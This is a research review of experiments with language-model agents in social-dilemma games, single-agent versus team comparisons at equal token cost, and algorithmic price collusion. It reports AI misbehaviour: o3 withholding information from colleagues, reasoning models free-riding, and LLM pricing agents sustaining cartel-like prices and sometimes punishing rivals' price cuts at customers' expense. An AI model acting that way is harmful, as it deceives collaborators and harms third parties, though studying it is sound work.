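A selfish agent has less reason to cooperate in a public goods game, because it benefits from others' contributions whether or not it contributes. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Agents could keep their tokens or put them into a common fund, which the system multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the fund's members. If all seven belong to the same fund, each token contributed returns 0.23 tokens to every agent, including the contributor.

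Each round, agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. They received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewards or punishments. A punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from its target. If nobody punished, each agent would get 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less | Average payoff |
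|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Standard | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Standard | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
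| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, every reasoning model contributed less than every standard one. People in the experiment on which they based their design contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. Reasoning itself may not be what makes models free-ride, because o3-mini contributed more when it was set to reason with more effort. It is also hard to separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of a company's training, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and only one family of standard models did.

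Groups that contributed more didn't always earn more. Among the reasoning models, the high-effort version of o3-mini contributed the most, but its agents punished one another so much that they earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if they had all done nothing. Llama's agents contributed more than GPT-4o's but earned less, again because of punishment.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal, so o1-mini wasn't disobeying an instruction when it explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, whereas o3 was when it withheld information from its colleagues. The agents' names also changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation for generosity.

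Later evidence doesn't show a consistent effect of reasoning. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens tested 41 models with publicly available weights in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) and found no clear difference between reasoning models and others, but in Rehm's experiment, reasoning helped more groups survive. Neither study repeats the 2025 game with the same kind of models, so the original result may still hold for the early reasoning models that produced it.

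### From games to scientific work

Kumar and colleagues used six games, most with two groups of five agents. In their shared-resource game, ten agents can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The system triples whatever remains and divides it equally. If all ten take nothing, each gets 30. If all take 10, each gets 10. If one agent takes 10 and the rest take nothing, that agent gets 37, so the game is a social dilemma.

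The models came near the best joint outcome only 0.5 per cent of the time in this game and 2.4 per cent in a public goods game, but 64 per cent of the time in a game where the payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. In that last game, no agent gains by reducing its effort if all the others make the maximum. The models did far better when they had to coordinate than when they had to resist a temptation.

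Larger models came closer to the joint optimum, but a tenfold increase in size closed only about a twentieth of the gap between selfish play and that optimum. Asking a model to think about what the other agents might believe or intend also helped slightly.

The study's more ambitious aim was to predict how well the same models would work together on science. In each project, four small teams analysed a dataset, built a model, evaluated it and wrote a report, sharing a single computing budget. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1. Kumar and colleagues ran more than 17,000 projects and estimated how the scores varied with behaviour in the games, after allowing for model size and ability-test results. The table gives the estimated change in score, in hundredths, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each behaviour.

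| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the lowest effort counts | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Contributions to avert a shared loss | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Withdrawals for team production | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Taking from the common pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (may be zero) |
| Taking from the pool when others can punish | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
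| Contributions to the group in a public goods game | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

Behaviour in the games is associated with later performance, but the table doesn't show that cooperative models consistently make better teams. Models that contributed more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Only withdrawals for team production were clearly associated with all three scores in the same direction, and that behaviour is hard to interpret. Each worker draws on a shared pool to improve its own work, and the system fails if either team's work is too poor. The best joint outcome requires everyone to withdraw 6 of a possible 10 units. A lower withdrawal isn't necessarily more cooperative, because taking less than 6 is shirking and taking more is wasteful.

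The large, opposite estimates for the two common-pool games also warrant caution. A model that takes a lot in one version probably takes a lot in the other, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. The game scores vary only across 41 models, but the analysis treats thousands of results as independent after adjusting for measured differences, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues present the link as an association, not a cause. They suggest using the games for screening because one round of all six takes about 1.5 minutes, while a single science project takes about 10.

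### A disposition or a strategy?

A model's choices in a game may not reflect a stable disposition. Rehm showed agents the same proposed law, which would expel one member, and varied a note at the end of the prompt. Under severe scarcity, agents given no note accepted their own expulsion 34 per cent of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

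Other changes in wording had much less effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story for two models and saw largely the same patterns, and Kumar and colleagues rewrote their instructions and found no measurable effect. Models may therefore respond strongly to hints about which goals to pursue but only weakly to how an experimenter phrases the rules.

The models' training data also probably includes discussions of many of these games. The standard instructions that Kumar and colleagues used name the games, and those for the lowest-effort game state that the best outcome is for everyone to choose 10. The rewritten instructions drop the names, but a model could still recognise a public goods game from its payoffs. A better test would change the numbers until the textbook answer is wrong. If the multiplier in the seven-agent game were 8 instead of 1.6, each token contributed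 to a fund shared by all seven would return 1.14 tokens to its contributor, so contributing would be in each agent's interest. A model that still recommended free-riding would be repeating the textbook answer instead of working out its interests.

Most of these experiments also fill each group with copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GovSim too, gives the sensible reason that differences in ability could otherwise lead some agents to defer to others or exploit them. But testing a model only with copies of itself can't show whether it would withstand exploitation. For example, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players do equally well with others of the same type, but only tit-for-tat limits its losses against a player who always defects.

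Piatti and colleagues tested a group against an outsider. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing, then a fifth arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. With the newcomer, 5 of 15 groups survived, compared with 8 of 15 without it, a difference that could be chance. The average catch fell from 66 tons to 35. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others talked to it. The group could not fine or expel anyone, so persuasion was its main defence. The newcomer was also GPT-4o, and may have been easier to persuade than an agent built to ignore what the others said.

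## Peer teams, managed teams and single agents at equal cost

Agents working on one task for one user have no shared resource to deplete, but the developer still has to choose how to organize the work. The options are a single language-model agent, a peer team whose members exchange messages as equals, and a managed team in which an orchestrator agent assigns the work and combines the results. In theory, a planner does at least as well as peers when communication uses no resources. In practice, language models use tokens, the fragments of words that they read and write, for every message, so a team may outperform a single agent only because it used more tokens.

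### What a discussion costs

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate answers the tokens used in a debate would buy. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and in every round after the first, each agent reads the latest message from each of the others. The debate then takes KT model calls, and in each later round the agents read K(K − 1) messages between them. If a message accounts for a fraction r of the tokens in an ordinary call, the debate costs as much as

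KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples, meaning separate answers by the same model to the same question. Five agents who debate for two rounds make 10 calls and read 20 messages. If messages are half of each call's tokens, the reading costs as much as 10 more calls, so the debate costs as much as 20 samples. A third round would raise this to 35.

A single agent can spend the same budget by answering 20 times and choosing its most common answer. The agent gives each answer without seeing the others, so any improvement comes from repetition alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recalculates results from *Debate or vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, five agents who debated were right 71.5 per cent, and a vote among those agents' opening answers was right 74.7 per cent. On average, the agents would therefore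 have been right more often if they had voted without debating.

Experimenters can rarely match two systems exactly, because tokens, calls, money and time don't increase in proportion to one another. An inexact match is often enough to draw a conclusion. If a single agent does as well as a team while using fewer resources, the team's extra resources brought no benefit. If a team beats a single agent that used at least as many resources, the improvement came from the extra agents. If a team beats a single agent that used fewer resources, the cause could be either the teamwork or the extra resources.

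### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of agents on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The arrangements were a single agent; three agents working separately, whose outputs a program joined together; a peer team of three that debated for three rounds; a managed team of three workers and an orchestrator; and a hybrid in which the workers could also message one another. The current version of the paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and task set. The table gives the share of tasks completed on five of the six sets.

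| Tasks | Single agent | Separate agents | Peer team | Managed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |

Compared with a single agent, the results range from 80.8 per cent better, for managed teams on financial analysis, to 70.0 per cent worse, for separate agents on planning.

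Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these jobs one after another, and in Kim and colleagues' examples it searched too narrowly. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A managed team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

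In the sixth set, which tested command-line tasks, single agents completed 34 per cent, separate agents 35 per cent and managed teams 28 per cent. The managed teams' success relative to single agents therefore came entirely from the financial tasks. On the other five sets, managed teams averaged about 40 per cent and single agents about 48.

Whether a team had a manager mattered much less than the kind of task. Peer teams scored 3 to 5 points higher on office work, web research and planning, while managed teams scored about 2 points higher on financial analysis and 1 point higher on software repair, a difference of about two tasks out of 160. Kim and colleagues report overall averages of 47.7 per cent for peer teams, 46.6 for single agents and 46.3 for managed teams. The figures for single agents and managed teams match the averages over only four of the task sets. Including software repair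 and the command-line tasks lowers them to about 45.5 and 44 respectively.

Kim and colleagues tested three newer models only on web research, and again neither peer teams nor managed teams were clearly better. GPT-5.2 scored 48 per cent in both. Gemini 3 Pro scored 50 per cent in a peer team and 44 in a managed one, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 40 per cent in a peer team and 48 in a managed one.

Kim and colleagues intended to give all arrangements equal budgets, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for each. Their other figures are hard to reconcile with equal budgets. Single agents took about 7 turns per task, peer teams 26 and managed teams 28. Single agents also achieved about three times as much success per token. Since success rates were similar, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. If the budgets were unequal, the teams had the larger ones,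 which makes their small average gains less impressive.

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45 per cent of the tasks by itself. They call this their most robust result, but under their strictest statistical test, the evidence that extra agents help less on tasks where single agents do well is no longer significant. That test supports a weaker claim, that all arrangements do better on such tasks. The results also include exceptions to the 45 per cent threshold. Peer teams did better than single agents on office work, where single agents already completed 63 per cent of tasks, and managed teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where single agents completed only 34 per cent.

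Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the configurations they had held back. For all three newer models, however, it predicted that the hybrid would do best, and the hybrid never came first.

Larger teams spend more of their effort coordinating. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula in which n agents take about 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724 turns. Three agents would take about 24 turns and ten would take about 157, although the largest team they tried had nine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, teams of seven did best. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Eight isn't necessarily the best size, because total token use kept rising as teams grew, and tokens per agent doesn't measure the quality of the software.

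### How far errors spread

The main argument for a manager in this research is reliability. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, January 2026) described an earlier version with 180 configurations and four task sets. It reported that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. It explained error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

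Separate agents cannot have failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because single agents failed at 53.4 per cent of the tasks. A team that failed at every task would have failed 1.9 times as often.

The current version keeps both numbers but redefines them as "trace-level" estimates, calculated from logs of the agents' tokens, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Peer teams score 7.8 on this scale and hybrids 5.1. Kim and colleagues add a task-level measure, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Applying this definition to their average success rates gives 1.18 for separate agents, 1.01 for managed teams and 0.98 for peer teams. The trace-level figure had no significant effect of its own on success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams.

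Managed teams were slightly better than peer teams at catching some mistakes. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1 per cent in managed teams, 11.5 in peer teams and 16.8 among separate agents. The rates of omitting something the agents had already established were 8.3, 11.2 and 24.1 per cent respectively. Peers who read each other's work therefore caught many of the same errors as a manager, and they completed slightly more tasks on average.

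### Equal thinking, equal calls

Tran and Kiela (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. Each question required linking several facts, for example by finding a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place. They tested five team designs, including a chain of workers that each handled one step, a debate and a group of specialists.

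With 100 thinking tokens, teams did better than single agents. Single agents averaged 29.0 per cent, chains of workers 36.4 and debates 37.0. But 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0 per cent, chains 37.6 and debates 38.0. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above 100, a single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best, and it used fewer thinking tokens than any of the teams.

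The averages combine models with opposite results. With a budget of 500 tokens, single agents beat debates by about 4 points on the two models with publicly available weights, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. On Google's two Gemini 2.5 models, debates were ahead by about 2 points. Two flaws in the budgets favour the teams. Tran and Kiela distrust the Gemini budgets because a single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of its limit, while a team's repeated calls produced more of it. The budget also excludes prompts, so the messages that team members read from one another didn't count towards it.

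Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write after reading C. Processing can't create information about the answer, so

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I(Y; M) is the amount of information that M gives about Y. A reader who sees only the messages therefore can't, in principle, do better than one who sees the original material and makes full use of it.

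Real models don't make full use of long material. A model may miss a fact on page 140 of a 300-page file, and three agents that read 100 pages each might catch it. The inequality allows this, because the agents' messages may contain more information than a single agent picks up from the whole file. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams can match a single agent, and sometimes beat it, when the material is long or full of distractions.

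Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost*, compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor that took the actions and a critic, all using the same small model. In a simulated household, the single agent completed 75.4 per cent of 134 tasks and the team completed 76.9 per cent, a difference of two tasks. They held the number of model calls equal only while a program searched for better prompts. In the test, the team made 32 calls per task and the single agent made 18.

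The search left the planner and critic with empty prompts. They still intervened, using default instructions, but the critic never changed the executor's decision. On an online shopping test the team scored lower, 0.185 against 0.245, though this could be chance. The household result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 7, so a modest benefit is still possible. It also comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, which may be too weak to play distinct roles.

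Developers have raised similar doubts. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's argument that much of the apparent advantage of its own kind of multi-agent system comes from more computation. Kim and colleagues cite *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a 2025 post by Cognition, which makes a coding agent.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined the published tables of nine studies, covering 516 team configurations, and sorted the comparisons by what the single agent was allowed to do.

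| What the single agent could do | Comparisons | Average difference in accuracy (team minus single agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Give one answer | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Give several answers and combine them, for example by voting | 360 | −5.1 points |
| Work under the same limit as the team on one resource | 114 | −1.2 points |
| Either of the last two | 474 | −4.2 points |

On average, teams did worse than even one answer from a single agent, mainly because one paper, whose debate methods did poorly, supplied half of those comparisons. In studies that reported results for both one answer and several, teams beat the one answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, they did not beat several answers, but most of those 53 leads over one answer were small enough to be due to chance.

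The figure of −4.2 points describes nine selected studies and is not an estimate of how teams perform in general. *PACE* is a preprint by one author, who chose the first five studies without a systematic search, and six of the nine were designed to question the benefits of teams. Leaving out the paper with the most comparisons reduces the deficit to 2.9 points. The deficit was smallest, at 1.2 points, where researchers controlled a resource, which they did only in Tran and Kiela's study and part of Kim and colleagues'.

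The audit also uses a statistical model to predict the average result of another study of this kind. If single agents in that study were right half the time, teams could plausibly be right 37 to 53 per cent of the time. The evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that teams usually beat single agents at equal cost, though particular teams may.

### Why discussion can lower accuracy

If every agent reads the same question and documents, their messages depend only on that material and on chance, so the messages add no information about the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this for any number of agents and rounds. Discussion may still help, because a model rarely extracts everything from a document at once, and discussing it is a way of thinking for longer. But an agent can also think for longer alone, or answer several times and vote among its answers. Experiments are needed to find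 out which of these uses the tokens best.

Discussion can also make agents worse. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30 per cent chance of being put right, and a right agent has a 10 per cent chance of being misled. If a fraction p of the agents are right, the expected change in one round is

0.3(1 − p) − 0.1p.

Discussion leaves accuracy unchanged when p, the share of agents who are right, is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. It raises accuracy below that threshold and lowers it above. Agents who start at 60 per cent rise to 66 after one round, while agents who start at 90 per cent fall to 84. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 75. Discussion can do harm when most agents are already right, because few remain to be corrected and many can be misled, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be misled.

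The model assumes that these chances stay the same however many of an agent's colleagues are right, which is unrealistic if agents follow the majority. An outside check, such as software tests that blocked nine out of ten harmful changes, would cut the chance of being misled from 10 to 1 per cent and raise the threshold to about 97 per cent. But a single agent could use the same tests, so a fair comparison has to give them to both.

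Discussion can make a group's vote less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Five agents who are each right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 84 per cent of the time. At the rates above, one round of discussion raises each agent's accuracy to 72 per cent. If it also brings them all to the same answer, the vote is right only 72 per cent of the time, because voting improves accuracy only when the voters make different mistakes.

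Sajjadi Mohammadabadi observed this loss of independence in an experiment with 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, debated for three rounds and answered 56.7 per cent correctly. A vote among 16 separate answers reached 58.1 per cent with about 30 per cent fewer tokens, though the 1.4-point difference in accuracy could be chance. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five agents that never communicated. A user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability therefore has more reason to trust agents that haven't communicated.

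### Teams of different models

Using different models might help if the problem is shared mistakes. When three models are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 65 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60 per cent if they always make the same mistakes. The benefit depends on the models being about equally good. If one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the majority is right only 74 per cent of the time even with independent errors, so using the best model alone would be better.

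Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. On average, mixed teams of peers scored 2 points more than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points less. Managed teams did better with the stronger model as workers than as the orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42 per cent, while a strong orchestrator and weak workers scored 37 per cent. The order was the same for OpenAI's and Google's models.

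These figures are rough. Kim and colleagues present the 42 per cent score as a 31 per cent improvement on an all-strong team in one place and as a one-point loss in another, because they use different baselines. The small gain among peers also came mostly from the stronger model.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their errors overlapped less than those of two copies of one model, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. Reducing the overlap in errors helps a vote only if the right answer is common enough to win.

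### When each agent has part of the evidence

The argument that messages add no information fails when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose three agents each see one coin and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. They can work out the answer if they combine what all three saw, but knowing only two of the coins leaves them guessing. Voting wouldn't help, because each agent would still be voting on the basis of one coin.

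Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a less extreme case known as a hidden profile. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six other criteria, which favoured the right one. The agents could find the right candidate only by combining what they knew.

| Arrangement | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
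|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 777 | 92.5% |
| Vote among 5 agents with partial evidence | 3,965 | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 answers from partial evidence | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate among 5 agents with partial evidence | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| The same, but with messages from unrelated questions | 34,819 | 24.8% |

Debate did much better than a vote at nearly equal cost, because voting only reinforced the evidence that misled everyone. But choosing a candidate at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. The debaters also did worse than agents who received irrelevant messages, although those agents used more tokens. When a debater and its four colleagues all favoured the same wrong candidate, the debater abandoned that candidate only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when the messages were irrelevant. The agents also left most of their private evidence out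 of the discussion. All five shared all of their private evidence on only 6 per cent of questions.

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that groups of agents got better results with a better way of sharing. They compared the groups with as many independent agents as could run on the same number of tokens, using a demanding standard called pass@n, which counts the independent agents as successful if any one of the n is right. If seven agents are each right 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least one is right 52 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁷). Even a perfect judge choosing among the seven answers couldn't exceed that, so a group that does must have produced right answers that its members wouldn't have reached separately.

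When every agent had the same information, none of the existing methods that He and colleagues tested beat even a majority vote at equal cost. When the facts were divided among the agents, groups did best when each member passed on its private facts instead of arguing for an answer. These groups beat pass@n with models of three sizes, and by about a third with the 27-billion-parameter model. The contrast with the failed debates suggests that agents need to exchange evidence more than opinions, although He and colleagues also used larger models than those debates did.

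He and colleagues then trained models, without an answer key, on messages that had passed the group's own checks, such as whether a member had included all its private facts in its first message. After two rounds of this training, groups using a 9-billion-parameter model also beat pass@n.

In these comparisons, each independent agent had only one member's share of the facts. The results show that agents with divided knowledge should communicate, but not that dividing the knowledge was a good idea. In the hidden-profile test above, one agent with all the evidence was five times as accurate as the debating team and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. A team is therefore most useful when one agent can't be given all the information, perhaps because there is too much for it to use well or because the owners won't share it.

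He and colleagues also let peers decide how to organise themselves. Each agent could read one message but could give this right to another agent. An agent that collected enough of these rights could read everything and became a hub. Identical copies of the 27-billion-parameter model formed hubs without being told to, and their accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. When a limit on how much each agent could read made a single hub impossible, the agents passed information in relays instead. Groups whose prompt described this organisation beat pass@n with less than half as many tokens, although He and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive rather than a formal test.

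## When agents cooperate at the expense of others

Each team in the last section worked for one user, who gained if its agents cooperated well. In a market, agents work for different owners, and the people most affected by their cooperation are often customers who have no part in it.

### Two firms and their customers

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost $2 each to make. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 14 − 2p + r units. If it raises its price by $1, it loses two sales, one of them to its rival. When each firm sets its most profitable price given its rival's, both charge $6. If they set prices together to maximise their combined profit, both charge $8.

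The table measures the customers' gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would pay for what they buy and the price they pay.

| Outcome | Prices (A, B) | Profit of A | Profit of B | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $6, $6 | $32 | $32 | $64 | $128 |
| Cartel | $8, $8 | $36 | $36 | $36 | $108 |
| A undercuts the cartel | $6.50, $8 | $40.50 | $27 | $47.25 | $114.75 |

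The cartel is a Pareto improvement on competition for the two firms, since each gains $4. But customers lose $28. They pay $2 more for each of the 12 units they still buy, or $24 in all, and they stop buying another 4 units that together were worth $4 more to them than the old price. The firms collect the $24 but lose $16 of profit on the missing sales.

If customers paid each firm $5 to keep competing, the firms would earn more than in the cartel and customers would still be $18 better off. But many customers would have to organise the payment, and each would rather leave it to the others. The cartel can survive because two firms can cooperate more easily than their customers can.

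The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because either can earn $40.50 by undercutting the other. By the earlier formula, the threat of a permanent return to competition sustains the cartel if the firms' discount factor is at least (40.5 − 36)/(40.5 − 32), or about 0.53. The folk theorem applies to cartels as well as to more welcome kinds of cooperation.

### Programs that keep prices high

Competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not cover programs that reach high prices without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied simple Q-learning programs that set prices for competing firms and had no way to communicate. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with cuts of their own. Later researchers have disputed how much of this behavior is strategy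 and how much is a by-product of how the programs learn.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93 for the standard version of this market, in which each unit costs 1. Those figures imply that a full cartel raises each firm's profit by about half and customers lose around 1.7 times as much as the two firms gain.

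Q-learners take a long time to train, which limits their use in real markets. Fish and colleagues replaced them with GPT-4, which needs no training for the task. As Garra recounts, they ran 42 markets for 300 rounds each. Before each round, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices and its own notes from the round before. Fish and colleagues told all the agents to maximise long-run profit. They also warned half of them not to undermine profitability and reminded the other half that a lower price can bring more sales. They told neither group to collude, but both charged more than the competitive price. The agents warned about profitability charged much more than the others, and sometimes even more than the monopoly price.

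Fish and colleagues gave two reasons to think that the threat of punishment kept prices up. An agent tended to lower its price after its rival did. And when the researchers reset a market and replaced an agent's notes with ones expressing worry about a price war, the agent charged more.

Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found the same difference between the two prompts but much lower prices. With the first prompt, 76 per cent of markets ended above the competitive price and about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

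### Forcing a price cut

Two firms' prices can move together even if neither is punishing the other. In the worked example, a firm maximizing only this round's profit lowers its price by 25 cents for each dollar its rival cuts. To show that firms are enforcing a cartel, a researcher needs to know how the others would respond if one cheated, but cheating may never occur while the cartel is working.

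Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, solve this by pausing a simulated market, cloning it with all the agents' histories and notes, and forcing one agent in the clone to cut its price for a single round. Both versions then continue with the same random numbers, so any later difference comes from the cut, apart from some noise in how the models run. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that then charges 1.63 in the clone but 1.81 in the original has followed the whole cut. A rival that only maximises its current profit would follow between 29 and 44 per cent of a cut in this market. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it is larger than that and leaves the firm that cut its price no better off.

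The table gives prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Agents | Price | Share of a cut that the rival follows | Does cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 130% | No |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 1.86 | 9% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 0.13 | 23% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.23 | 101% | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0% | Yes |
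| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat | 1.16 | 100% | No |

The Q-learners punish rivals that cut prices, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But of the nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was 14 per cent above the competitive level, which could be due to chance.

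Most of the other high prices came from habit. Tran and Yu showed this by multiplying every amount of money in the market by ten. This changes nothing real, so an agent that understood the market would also multiply its price by ten and stay at the same point on the scale. In six of seven cases the agents' prices moved on the scale, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 1.86 to 0.98. These agents were apparently choosing numbers that looked reasonable. At 1.86, Qwen3-8B charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned less than it would have under competition. Both the firms and their customers lost, so this wasn't even cooperation at the customers' expense.

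These results weaken the earlier evidence of punishment. A version of gpt-oss-20b with no goal beyond the current round had no reason to punish, but it still tended to follow its rival's past prices. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. But Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so the agents that Fish and colleagues studied may have punished price cuts. The experiment with replaced notes does show that concern about a price war can raise an agent's price, but an agent with that concern might still not punish a rival's price cut.

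The last two rows of the table show that identical prices can have different causes. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small model against different rivals. Against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its costs, which kept it close to the competitive price. Against a tit-for-tat player, it learned to keep prices high but never to respond to a cut. Against a rival that kept undercutting the monopoly price, it learned to match each cut. Tran and Yu then paired each of the last two agents with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. An agent that cut its price by 10 per cent would have made more money in the first pair and lost money in the second.

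The agents in the second pair had in effect learned tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments. Reciprocity protects a cooperator from exploitation, and here it also protected a high price from competition, though unreliably. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that enforced their prices against a 10 per cent cut, and in two of the nine the copies undercut each other into a price war. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them.

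A harsher response, which Tran and Yu call a price war, was to answer a cut with a price well below both the rival's price and the competitive level. This would have stopped the rival from cheating for ten rounds and earned the model more during training, but no run discovered it unaided because the model hardly ever tried prices that low. When Tran and Yu forced the model to fight some price wars, it learned to start them itself, though mostly in situations like those in which it had been forced. Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had thirty times as much experience.

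Q-learners can reach a cartel-like outcome without punishing each other. In a simulated financial market, they moved 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel trading, yet neither trader reacted when the other deviated from this behaviour. Bad luck had made aggressive trades look unprofitable, so the learners had stopped trying them.

Tran and Yu warn that their findings don't rule out collusion by language models. They forced cuts lasting only one round, trained only small models, and tested leading models only from OpenAI.

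### More sellers, and different ones

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that regulators should care about prices rather than the reasoning behind them, because a high price costs customers the same whether it comes from a cartel or from habit. But the cause affects how long high prices are likely to last. If sellers charge high prices out of habit, a competitor can undercut them and keep the customers it wins, whereas a cartel would retaliate.

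Keppo and colleagues measured how far agents based on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices above the competitive level. The agents didn't know how demand depended on price, and their instructions specified how far ahead to plan.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
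| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller patient agent | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

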